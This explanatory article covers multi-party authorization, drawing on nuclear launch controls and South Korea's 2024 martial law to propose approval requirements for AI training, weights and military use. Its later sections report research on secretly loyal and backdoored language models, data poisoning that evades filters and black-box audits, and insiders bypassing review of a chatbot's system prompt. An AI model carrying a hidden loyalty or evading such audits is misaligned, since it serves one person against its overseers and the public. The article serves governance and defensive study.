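# Multi-Party Authorization and the Two-Person Rule for Powerful AI Systems

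## What multi-party authorization is and what it is meant to prevent

Multi-party authorization requires several parties to approve an act before it can take effect. Its simplest form is the two-person rule, under which no one may perform a sensitive act without a second authorized person. Nuclear forces, banks and cryptographers rely on such requirements, and researchers have proposed them for powerful AI systems, where they would apply to acts such as starting a large training computation, getting access to a finished model and commanding autonomous weapons. Some of these proposals are meant to guard against thieves and careless employees. Others are meant to keep the head of a company or a state from using an AI workforce to carry out orders that a human staff would refuse.

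*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want the system to have ethical limits, but management says limits would harm productivity, and the company trains the system to follow any legal instruction. Suppose the chief executive then tells it to train the next model to serve him in secret. That may be legal, in which case the system would do it. With human engineers, he would have had to persuade a whole department, and any of them could have quit, stalled or gone to a newspaper. Under multi-party authorization, the work would not start until other people, such as a director and an outside auditor, had also approved it.

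A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are often hundreds of billions of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights or substantially changes them, and compute is the chips and processing time used to train and run a model. Weights are stored as a file, so a thief can copy them. A frontier training run is harder to hide or repeat because few organizations can pay for one. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

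### Approval and its weaker relatives

A key holder is a person or body whose approval counts, whether it is given by physical key, code, digital signature or vote. The quorum is the number of approvals, *k*, that an act needs from the *n* key holders. Blocking the act takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. If an act needs three approvals out of five, for example, any three key holders can block it, because only two remain to approve it. When *k* equals *n*, every key holder has a veto.

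Requiring several key holders to approve an order adds little protection unless they are independent, meaning that no one person or cause can secure the approval of several of them, or disable several of them, at once. Suppose that each of two key holders would wrongly approve a certain kind of order one time in ten. If they judge independently, both approve it one time in a hundred. If both owe their jobs to the person who gives the order and are similarly afraid of losing them, both could approve it close to one time in ten, and the second key would add almost no protection.

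Approval in this sense differs from consultation, in which the decision-maker may go ahead even if advisers object. It also differs from logging, which records an act, and from review, in which someone reads the record later. Forethought weighs these options for AI research inside a company. Much of that research is ambiguous. Training a model with a hidden loyalty, for example, could be sabotage or an honest test of whether auditors can find one. The company could let its AI systems do such work, log it, and later check whether it fit the requester's duties. Or it could train the systems to decline until several people have signed off, with more signatures required for projects that use more compute.

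Logging is cheaper and delays nobody, which matters if researchers make thousands of requests a day. However, reviewers see an act only after it has happened. That is tolerable for a wasteful experiment, but not for an act that cannot be undone or one that gives the person under review power over the reviewers.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described an early version of the idea for AI, which they called "shareable execution control". Each stakeholder in an AI system would control some part of its execution. Their simplest example is a computer that will not run a program until several users have entered their passwords. If the stakeholders do not trust software to prevent cheating, they could divide the system's physical components among themselves.

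ARCHES justifies shared control more by rivalry between institutions than by fear of any one leader. If an "Alpha Institute" worries about the risks that a "Beta Institute" might take with a new technology, each could grant the other some control over its own use of the technology, and neither would need to race. Critch and Krueger also saw that starting and stopping a system may call for different rules. Shutting down some systems might require every overseer's agreement, while any single overseer might have the right to shut down others. They warned that a system is not worth sharing if key holders keep stopping it, and that once a society depends on the system, key holders could use the threat of switching it off for extortion. They would therefore give the power to shut it down only to trustworthy institutions and make that power revocable.

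### The argument from lost refusal

The political case for multi-party authorization starts from the observation that even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. According to Forethought, this dependence is what spreads power through society, because the people a ruler needs can refuse, delay or leak information. They also watch one another. On Forethought's account, military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a general considering a coup cannot count on others to join.

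AI could do these people's work. A leader who can staff an army or a ministry with AI systems does not have to persuade people to cooperate. The replacement would not have to be complete, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If this is right, large undertakings will no longer depend on many people's cooperation simply because of their size. Someone would have to build in that dependence deliberately, for example by requiring several people to approve certain orders.

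An alternative is for the AI systems themselves to refuse. Forethought also recommends this, saying that companies and governments should train AI systems to follow the law and not only instructions. It does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because those in government and the military would attract so much scrutiny. But it doubts that training for lawfulness will work in every situation. Heads of state and executives have legitimate authority and will press for obedience. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is, and a war could rush systems into service before anyone has tested them well. An advantage of multi-party authorization is that the AI system only has to wait for approval, without judging the order itself. Whether that is enough depends on the people who give approval, so the two approaches seem complementary.

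In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that the dangers they described depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of that time, and in most cases on governments and armies using it widely. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which lists multi-party authorization among possible rules for autonomous weapons, concedes that safeguards may slow adoption and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition before its checks can matter.

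### Refusal in practice: South Korea, December 2024

The same post gives a recent example of the human check that AI could remove. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional authority to demand that he lift it. According to the Constitutional Court's ruling (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), he told commanders to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had gathered to vote.

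The troops' helicopters needed approval from one officer, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, to enter Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes and argues that it gave lawmakers time to reach the building, where they voted to lift martial law at 01:02. The Diplomat (2025) also credits the colonel and adds that vague orders hampered the operation. Won also describes how the legal director of the Army's 1st Corps reported that an order to set up a joint command room was illegal. The corps sent no troops, though other corps did. Won adds that the deputy head of the intelligence service did not carry out an order from the president himself to help with arrests.

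Kim's refusal is the closest of these to multi-party authorization. His approval was a standing requirement, he belonged to a different command from the special forces on board, and the helicopters waited. But the requirement was an airspace rule, and it delayed them by only 40 minutes. The Constitutional Court credited the Assembly's success more broadly to public resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively.

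Some of the best-known refusals look less clear-cut two years later. Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the Army's special forces, said within days that he had defied the defense minister's order to drag lawmakers out. Semafor's *South Korea’s military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) quotes a general calling such an order "clearly an illegal act". But Kwak had already sent his troops to parliament, as Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) noted, and in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to nine years in prison. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists five former commanders, including Kwak, who received terms of up to 18 years.

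Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told his troops to stop at Seogang Bridge, short of the Assembly, and the Defense Ministry decorated him for refusing illegal orders. Investigators then found evidence that he had first passed the order on. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that he told units to take their batons and remove people from the Assembly, then reversed himself at around one in the morning. One special prosecutor had judged his conduct passive or a refusal and not charged him. A second indicted him in August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. His defense is that he took the deployment for an unannounced drill and held his men back on purpose. The trial opened on November 12, 2026, and the judges objected to how prosecutors presented their evidence (박, 2026, *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판…法,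 종합특검에 "부동의 진술조서 현출 안 돼" 지적*).

The human check was partial and improvised, and the people who supplied it took a legal risk whether they obeyed or refused. It seems to have worked because the operation depended on many pilots, air controllers, lawyers, police chiefs and infantry, and enough of them hesitated. In an AI force that ran on copies of one model, all the copies might hesitate, or none of them might. A multi-party requirement would restore some of the lost check, but it would rely on perhaps five key holders instead of several thousand people who could each cause delays, so it would matter far more who those five were.

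### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar sort the danger into three risk factors, and multi-party authorization bears on each of them differently.

*Loyalty to institutional leaders* means that AI systems openly obey the person in charge. In one scenario, an army buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Requiring several approvals is a direct remedy because the leader's order is visible and the system can wait for other people to confirm it.

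*Secret loyalties* are harder to prevent. A secretly loyal system appears to serve its institution while it works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that made it. Such a system would not ask the official key holders for permission before acting for that person, so the approvals have to happen while the model is being developed. Forethought suggests splitting development between teams, having several people review all the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that anyone can detect later tampering. It judged that in 2025 inserting a sophisticated loyalty took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Once AI systems do the research, an executive could have a loyalty inserted without involving colleagues, and each generation of models could pass it on to the next.

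*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Companies already keep versions of their models with few safety guardrails for internal use, and Forethought's report proposes multi-party permission as one way to control who can use them. But a small committee that alone controls the best model has exclusive access itself, which is one reason the report also recommends sharing capabilities with auditors, legislators and, where it is safe, the public.

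The factors reinforce one another. An executive whose AI engineers are openly loyal to him can use them to put secret loyalties into a model that an army later buys. A multi-party authorization requirement that applied only to the army's weapons would come too late to prevent this.

### Two different aims

Multi-party authorization can be used to stop theft, error and rogue subordinates, and to constrain the person at the top. These aims are easy to confuse, but a scheme can achieve the first without the second. In the United States, the nuclear two-person rule applies to the crews who handle the weapons but not to the president who orders their use.

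If two engineers at an AI company must approve any copying of model weights, neither a thief with one stolen password nor an angry administrator can copy them alone. The chief executive, however, can tell two engineers to approve, replace them if they refuse, or have the check removed from the software. The rule constrains the chief executive only if he cannot appoint, dismiss or bypass the approvers, or switch off the controls that enforce it. The term "insider", meaning someone with legitimate access who could misuse it, has to include the head of the organization. Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat to an AI company's security, because they may already have the permissions they would need or be able to demand them.

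It also admits that a powerful leader might strip such safeguards away, but gives three reasons to want them anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. People who hold a share of a decision will resist losing it. And many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would try to seize power only if the means fell into their hands. This last reason is a guess about motives, and it does not apply to someone who has planned for years.

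South Korean law required President Yoon to have his Cabinet deliberate before he declared martial law, but this check on the country's leader failed. He called 11 members to his office, several of whom testified that he only informed them of his decision, and he called nine others too late or not at all. The Constitutional Court found that the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned the proclamation either. Soldiers deployed anyway, because no one in the chain of command waited for those signatures. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, in part for denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). That judgment came 19 months after the declaration, and the courts were free to make it because the attempt had failed.

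## How nuclear weapons are kept from a single person's control

The fullest precedent for multi-party authorization is American control of nuclear weapons, which has gained safeguards in stages since the 1940s. People must work in pairs near a weapon. Several officers in different places must act before a land-based missile can be launched. Many weapons also contain a coded lock, and the people guarding the weapon need not have the code. The president, however, can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

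### Two people near the weapon

Under the two-person rule, both people must be able to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, an older order for the department's own work, required at least two authorized people from its personnel assurance program, each with a technical understanding of the task and in a position to notice such a step. A guard who does not know the procedure or a technician who is facing the other way therefore cannot be the second person. The Air Force's version has the same purpose, quoted in Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018): "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

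Crews did not always follow the rule. Blair (2015), a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a prominent critic of launch procedures, wrote that crews slept on duty in clear violation of it and that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. He also cites Air Force records that list nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. These range from broken equipment to deliberate safety violations, so the total is a poor measure of how often one person was alone with a weapon.

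### Keys, crews and votes

Land-based missiles also use a voting system, described in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) for the Federation of American Scientists. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. When an order arrives, each crew takes a sealed card from a safe and compares its codes with those in the order. The officers enter the number of the war plan, unlock the missiles with codes from the order, and turn their keys together at the set time. A crew casts one vote by turning its keys, and the missiles launch once two crews have done so.

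A launch needs votes from two of the five crews, and both officers in a crew must agree for it to vote, so four officers can launch. Six refusals might not stop them, as Knight-Boyle notes, since the six could make up three complete crews. But four refusals would be enough if they came from four different crews, because only one crew could then vote.

Launch keys are set far apart so that a launch requires a second officer. On the Titan II, an older missile, the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both at once. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) gives the usual gap as several meters and the time allowed as a few seconds. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied these controls for decades, adds that, from what he has read, every launch officer improvised a way to turn both keys alone. If that is even partly true, separating the keys protected against accidental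 or impulsive launches, but the main obstacle to a determined officer was the need for another crew's vote.

Launching missiles from a submarine reportedly takes four people: the captain and the officers responsible for navigation, missiles and launch control. The other three officers answer to the captain, so their approvals are probably less independent than those of missile crews in separate bunkers. Until 1997, some submarine crews that had lost contact with their commanders were still technically able to launch, because the Defense Department had not finished fitting a coded control device to all the missiles.

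### "Always" and "never"

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service, the command system gives the president the means to authorize use and prevents unauthorized or accidental use. Every extra approval helps prevent such use, but it also adds a way for a president's order to fail, since an officer may be dead or cut off, or a code may not arrive.

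A planner might require votes from two of five crews to guard against unauthorized launches while still allowing for the loss of some crews in a war. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each crew has a one in ten chance of being out of action in a war, and a one in a thousand chance of trying to launch without orders in peacetime. If one vote were enough, the chance of an unauthorized launch would be about one in 200. Requiring two votes would reduce it to about one in 100,000, and a war order would fail only about one time in 2,000. If all five crews had to vote, the order would fail about four times in ten. These figures hold only if crews fail independently, which they would not if a forged order fooled all five at once.

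Presidents have also pursued the "always" goal by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach civilian leaders. This predelegation is nearly the opposite of a two-person rule, because it adds people who can act alone. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal case seems to have ended in 1992. It had allowed the head of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, to use low-yield weapons against an attack, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to contact civilian authority. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, told her that leaders gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made predelegation easier to give up.

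### A lock that needs a number from elsewhere

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone from arming it without the right code. It came out of a worry about allies, whose aircraft in Europe stood ready to take off with American nuclear bombs by the early 1960s. American law left the decision to use them to the president, but Congress's atomic energy committee was concerned that the United States had legally "lost possession" of those bombs, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of a National Security Archive text. Bellovin (2004) adds in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other, Washington did not fully trust France, and the Soviet Union was extremely afraid of a nuclear-armed Germany.

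In June 1962 President Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), known as NSAM 160, which committed the government to putting locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four aims that such a lock could serve, each harder than the one before:

1. Stopping a single psychotic individual.
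2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat.
4. Making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim at least in part. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, which engineers had not yet developed.

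Under the 1962 plan, aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so they would temporarily get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner estimated the cost of five programs. The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, at about $23 million.

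Wiesner also pointed out that commanders at any level could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, and the officer would be as free to misuse it. A permissive action link (PAL) separates having the weapon from having the code, which allows a distant code holder to take part. It does not by itself determine how many people must approve, and the government still has to decide who gets the code.

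Many officers disliked the locks because they resented the suggestion that the military was untrustworthy and feared that locks would make weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, the generals accepted the locks because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front, where Soviet troops might capture them but could not use them. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program the government's highest priority. Even so, some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

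Recent PALs use a microprocessor and codes of six or 12 digits. They accept different codes for different groups of weapons, so one leaked code does not unlock the whole arsenal, and a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong tries. The limit on tries makes a short code tolerable. A thief with unlimited tries could work through all million possible six-digit codes, but if the lock allowed only ten, he would have one chance in 100,000 of finding the right one.

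### The dispute over the all-zeros code

According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), Strategic Air Command, which ran the Minuteman missiles, set the code for their locks to eight zeros. The crews all knew the code, and their checklist required them to confirm that no other digit had been dialed in. Blair writes that the command worried less about unauthorized launches than that the locks might interfere with a wartime order. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Blair in January 2004 that he had personally seen to the locks' installation. When Blair then told him about the code, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

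The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used an eight-zero code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the code switches are set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering another number. The March 1978 edition includes that step. Blair also quotes the command's official history for 1977, which attributes the change to a plan to save money on crews that required letting officers nap during their shifts. To make up for relaxing the two-person rule, the command took the code out of the bunkers and arranged for headquarters to send it with the launch order.

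Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused two devices. A PAL is inside the weapon, behind a tamper-resistant barrier, so it would stay with a warhead that someone took off the missile. The Minuteman switches belonged to what he calls a use control system, which governs the missile. Bellovin did not dispute the zeros and was not particularly surprised by them.

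He seems to be right about the name, and Blair's manuals seem to settle the substantive question. But Bellovin also overstated the point when he wrote that the threat behind PALs was physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. The third aim on Wiesner's list included preventing misuse by American forces, and the coded switches on missiles at home were meant to guard against launch officers, as Bellovin himself wrote in 2025.

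The device was supposed to require approval from outside the bunker, but for about fifteen years it did not. The keys and votes still guarded against a launch by a lone officer. The operators had disabled the device because it interfered with the job they cared about most, but McNamara continued to believe it was working.

### What the president can do alone

Presidential control began partly as a check on the military. Knight-Boyle writes that President Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima, which the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved. Truman took over that authority in August 1945, and the National Security Council put the principle in writing in 1948. During the Cold War, the need for a fast decision became another reason for presidential control. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts estimate that the president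 would have less than ten of those minutes to decide.

A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. To order a launch, the president contacts a command center, probably the one in the Pentagon, and identifies himself with a code from a card. This code does not unlock the weapons. Officers at the command center turn the order into a message of about 150 characters that includes the plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes, and they could send it within a minute. Crews could launch land-based missiles as little as two minutes after receiving the message, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

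Many people take part in launching US nuclear weapons, but none of them has the job of approving the president's decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described his role to Congress as helping to authenticate the order and making sure the president was fully informed. Authenticating an order means confirming that it came from the president, so a reckless order from the president would still be authenticated.

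The main remaining check is officers' duty to refuse an illegal order. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unprompted launch order should ask for more information instead of saying no. Colonel Kim did much the same with the helicopters over Seoul. But only senior officers at the command centers would know enough to ask. Crews in the bunkers would not know why the order had come and would have to presume it was lawful. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees much less protection against one who is "erratic in a war".

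Two officials have tried to add themselves as an informal check on nuclear orders. James Schlesinger, President Nixon's defense secretary, told commanders to check with him before acting on a nuclear order, and Milley gave similar instructions in January 2021. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no duty to follow either man's instructions, and each may have had little power to stop an order once he heard of it.

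### Proposals for a second approver

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed requiring two certifications before the United States could use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense, or a designee, would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general, or a designee, would certify that it was legal. Neither certification would be required if the country were under enemy attack. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* notes that most proposals of this kind separate first use from second use.

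Betts and Waxman argue that certification would secure the president's authority as well as limit it. At present, if a first-strike order seemed irrational, officers might carry it out, or they might refuse and damage civilian control of the military. Under the proposal, officers could lawfully resist an order that lacked either certificate and would have less reason to doubt one that had both. Requiring more people to take part would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to send a false order.

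Knight-Boyle objects that somebody would have to determine whether the country was under enemy attack, and an argument about that could delay a response or confuse the chain of command. She adds that a veto for unelected officials may be unconstitutional and is hard to reconcile with democratic control. She also argues against requiring any second approver, because that person might be dead or unreachable in a crisis, or might disagree, leaving the country unable to answer an attack.

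That last point has little force against Betts and Waxman's proposal, which exempts responses to an enemy attack and allows designees to certify. Her objection that the president appoints the secretary of defense seems more damaging, especially since he also appoints the attorney general. A president who is set on a first strike and under no attack has time to dismiss both and find acting replacements who will sign. Certification would probably protect better against a forged order or a sudden impulse than against a president with a week to prepare.

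*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, argues against changing the system, which it credits with helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is weak evidence about how the system would handle a reckless first-strike order, because no president is known to have given one.

Another approach is to get approvals in advance, without time pressure. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends that every pre-planned nuclear option go through a full policy and legal review and get the defense secretary's approval, in consultation with other senior officials. Lawyers already review the plans. But the president does not have to choose one of them, and planners can prepare a small new strike fairly quickly, with a shorter legal review.

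Congress has enacted none of these proposals. In January 2025, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require congressional approval for a first strike. That May, Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill that would have the defense secretary certify a first-strike order to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that the Constitution does not explain how much Congress may influence the way a president commands the armed forces.

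The question became more pressing after the United States began a bombing campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that the war had increased the risk of an unwise presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. By November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). The president's legal authority has not changed, and in practice any restraint still depends on the few senior officials who would hear the order first.

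### Keys under different masters

Almost all nuclear states claim some form of two-person rule, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, and many give a defense minister or chief of staff an important role in the decision. Those officials usually serve the same leader. A few arrangements have gone further by dividing control between people who answer to different authorities.

The clearest example is the Thor missile. Britain hosted 60 of these American-built missiles from the late 1950s until 1963, and Royal Air Force crews operated them. A British officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. The two governments had agreed that they would decide jointly on any launch. Neither officer could dismiss the other, and neither government could fire the other's officer for refusing. An attorney general lacks this independence.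 The arrangement also meant that a quarrel or a communications failure between London and Washington could have prevented a launch. Both governments could probably accept that risk because they had other nuclear weapons they could use alone.

The Soviet Union relied more on officials watching one another than on technical locks. It turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 and, as Bellovin describes it, divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. A general could not simply order a KGB officer to agree. However, all three chains of command ended with the Communist Party leadership, so the arrangement protected against mutiny but not against the leadership itself.

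Keeping warheads physically separate from the forces that would fire them slows a hasty decision and involves more people in it, but it has a similar limit, because the separate bodies still answer to one national leader. India has traditionally left its warheads with civilian nuclear and defense-research agencies and its missiles with the armed forces, so that no commander could launch before another body had delivered the warhead. Russia keeps many shorter-range warheads in depots under a separate directorate of its defense ministry, away from the units that would fire them. Separation also conflicts with "always", the requirement that weapons work whenever their use is properly ordered, because a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, and so does a missile kept ready in a sealed canister.

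### From warheads to model weights

Some of these safeguards transfer poorly to AI because a warhead is a scarce physical object. The United States has fewer than 4,000 in its stockpile, and two guards can see whether one is missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the guards may never learn of the theft. A PAL also stays with a weapon wherever it goes, but ordinary weights have no built-in lock. Encryption protects them only until somebody obtains the key or a decrypted copy. An encrypted file also can't limit wrong guesses at the key, because an attacker can start again with a fresh copy after each failure.

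Weapons and models also differ in how often people use them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so two officers can treat every launch order as exceptional. A popular AI model may answer millions of requests a day, and its developer needs the weights constantly to run, test and improve it. Two people cannot approve every answer. They could approve rarer acts, such as exporting the weights or retraining the model, but staff would be tempted, as the missile crews were, to bypass a step that got in the way of their work.

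Time pressure is usually a weaker objection to multi-party authorization for AI than for nuclear weapons. The argument for letting a president act alone depends heavily on having less than ten minutes to answer an attack. A company about to start a training run lasting weeks or months can usually wait a day for another signature. Military AI systems that must respond to incoming fire are closer to the nuclear case.

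## Deciding which AI decisions need several approvals, and how many

An AI company cannot require several approvals for everything its staff do. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with models, recommends multi-party authorization at several points in development, but warns that many security measures slow work so much that companies do not adopt them. Requiring several approvals makes most sense for rare actions whose harm would be hard to undo. Common actions with small or reversible effects can go ahead with a log entry or one colleague's agreement.

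### What one person could do alone

Someone who controls a large training run decides what the next model learns, and could leave out the safeguards or add a hidden loyalty. Large runs are few, slow and expensive, so they are probably the easiest place to require several approvals. But approval on the first day does not cover data that somebody adds in the third week.

A single person who copies the weights gets everything the training run produced, and no later vote can undo that. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer can train and test the model but needs a third party's approval to deploy or transfer it. This would deter theft and premature release, but it would not stop the developer from running the model internally for harmful purposes. The developer therefore also needs rules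 for internal use.

A model's instructions are much easier to change. Operators usually put a standing text, called the system prompt, before every conversation, and one edit can affect all users at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and said that someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review. Newsday noted that xAI had also blamed its staff in February, when somebody instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Evidently the software did not enforce the review. But xAI reversed the May change within days, so a second person's approval may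 be enough for changes of this kind.

A change in a model's loyalties is harder to find and reverse. *AI-Enabled Coups* treated secret loyalties as a future danger, and researchers have since built small-scale examples. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes that were trained to be secretly loyal to someone, then tested with black-box audits, in which auditors see only how a model behaves. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but they still caught few cases. Monitoring the training data reliably found the poisoned samples. This suggests that approval should come before a model is trained on the data, because an audit of the finished model may find nothing.

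Banerjee and Aarne would require several approvals for changes to training data, for updates to the filters that screen it, and for the deployment of a finished model. They would also have someone independent check that the deployed model is the one the key holders approved. Otherwise an insider could get approval for a clean model and swap in another. They have less confidence in data monitoring. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge that was given the exact details of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. If filters miss some of the poison, it matters more who can add data. However, approvals do little to stop poison from outside, because key holders could approve a poisoned dataset in good faith. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents, a number anyone could put on the public web, were enough to plant a hidden behavior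 in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

As Forethought warned, senior insiders are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in an AI. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that executives and technical leads will be among the last people AI replaces, and Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can pass off unusual access as a business need. Requiring approval from a quorum of their subordinates would be a weak check against planting such a loyalty.

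Removing a model's safeguards would let one person use it for hacking or weapons design without refusals, but such removal is hard to define as a single act. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. Requiring a quorum for every fine-tuning job would halt research, so a company could require one only for its strongest models, or only when somebody wants to run the result outside a monitored system.

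The amount of compute a user controls determines how many copies of a model they can run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. With one percent of a million copies, a single user would have the equivalent of ten thousand experts working day and night. None of their tasks would have to look suspicious, so the approval requirement should depend on the total compute one person controls.

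Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough armed systems to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need the approval of several high-ranking officials, possibly with a judicial veto. On this view, the requirement should cover orders to a large force, because a few drones cannot hold a capital.

The last candidate for multiple approvals is a change to the authorization rules. A person who can alone change the quorum or the list of key holders can also take any action the rules cover without anyone else's approval. For example, they could lower the quorum from three to one, approve their own request, and then restore the old rule. Changing the rules should therefore require at least as many approvals as the most closely guarded action they cover.

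### Starting and stopping

Stopping a training run by mistake usually does much less harm than starting the wrong one. Developers routinely save snapshots of the model during training, so they can resume from the latest one, and the main loss is idle time on expensive chips. If key holders wrongly approve a run, somebody may copy the resulting model before anyone notices the problem. It therefore makes sense to let one or two people stop a run that needed three approvals to start. A key holder with doubts can then act on them without first persuading a majority.

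Another way to make stopping easy is to let approvals expire. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for giving stakeholders a say over AI agents, would tie an operator's compute to a signed licence that depends on continuing approval. Nobody would have to order a stop, because the system would halt unless a quorum renewed its permission. But it would also halt if key holders lost their keys or could not agree.

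Making a system easy to shut off is dangerous when other people are depending on it. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops trying to encircle Russian forces near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Three people familiar with the command told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage there, as reported in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). According to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*, drones lost their video feeds, artillery units lost help with targeting, and the advance stalled. SpaceX disputes the account, but if it is right, one man who belonged to neither army affected a battle by shutting off a service.

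Fear of such a stop can cause trouble even if nobody uses it. Anthropic forbids using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after negotiations over those limits failed. The government argued in a court filing that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" and cannot see what its models do once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

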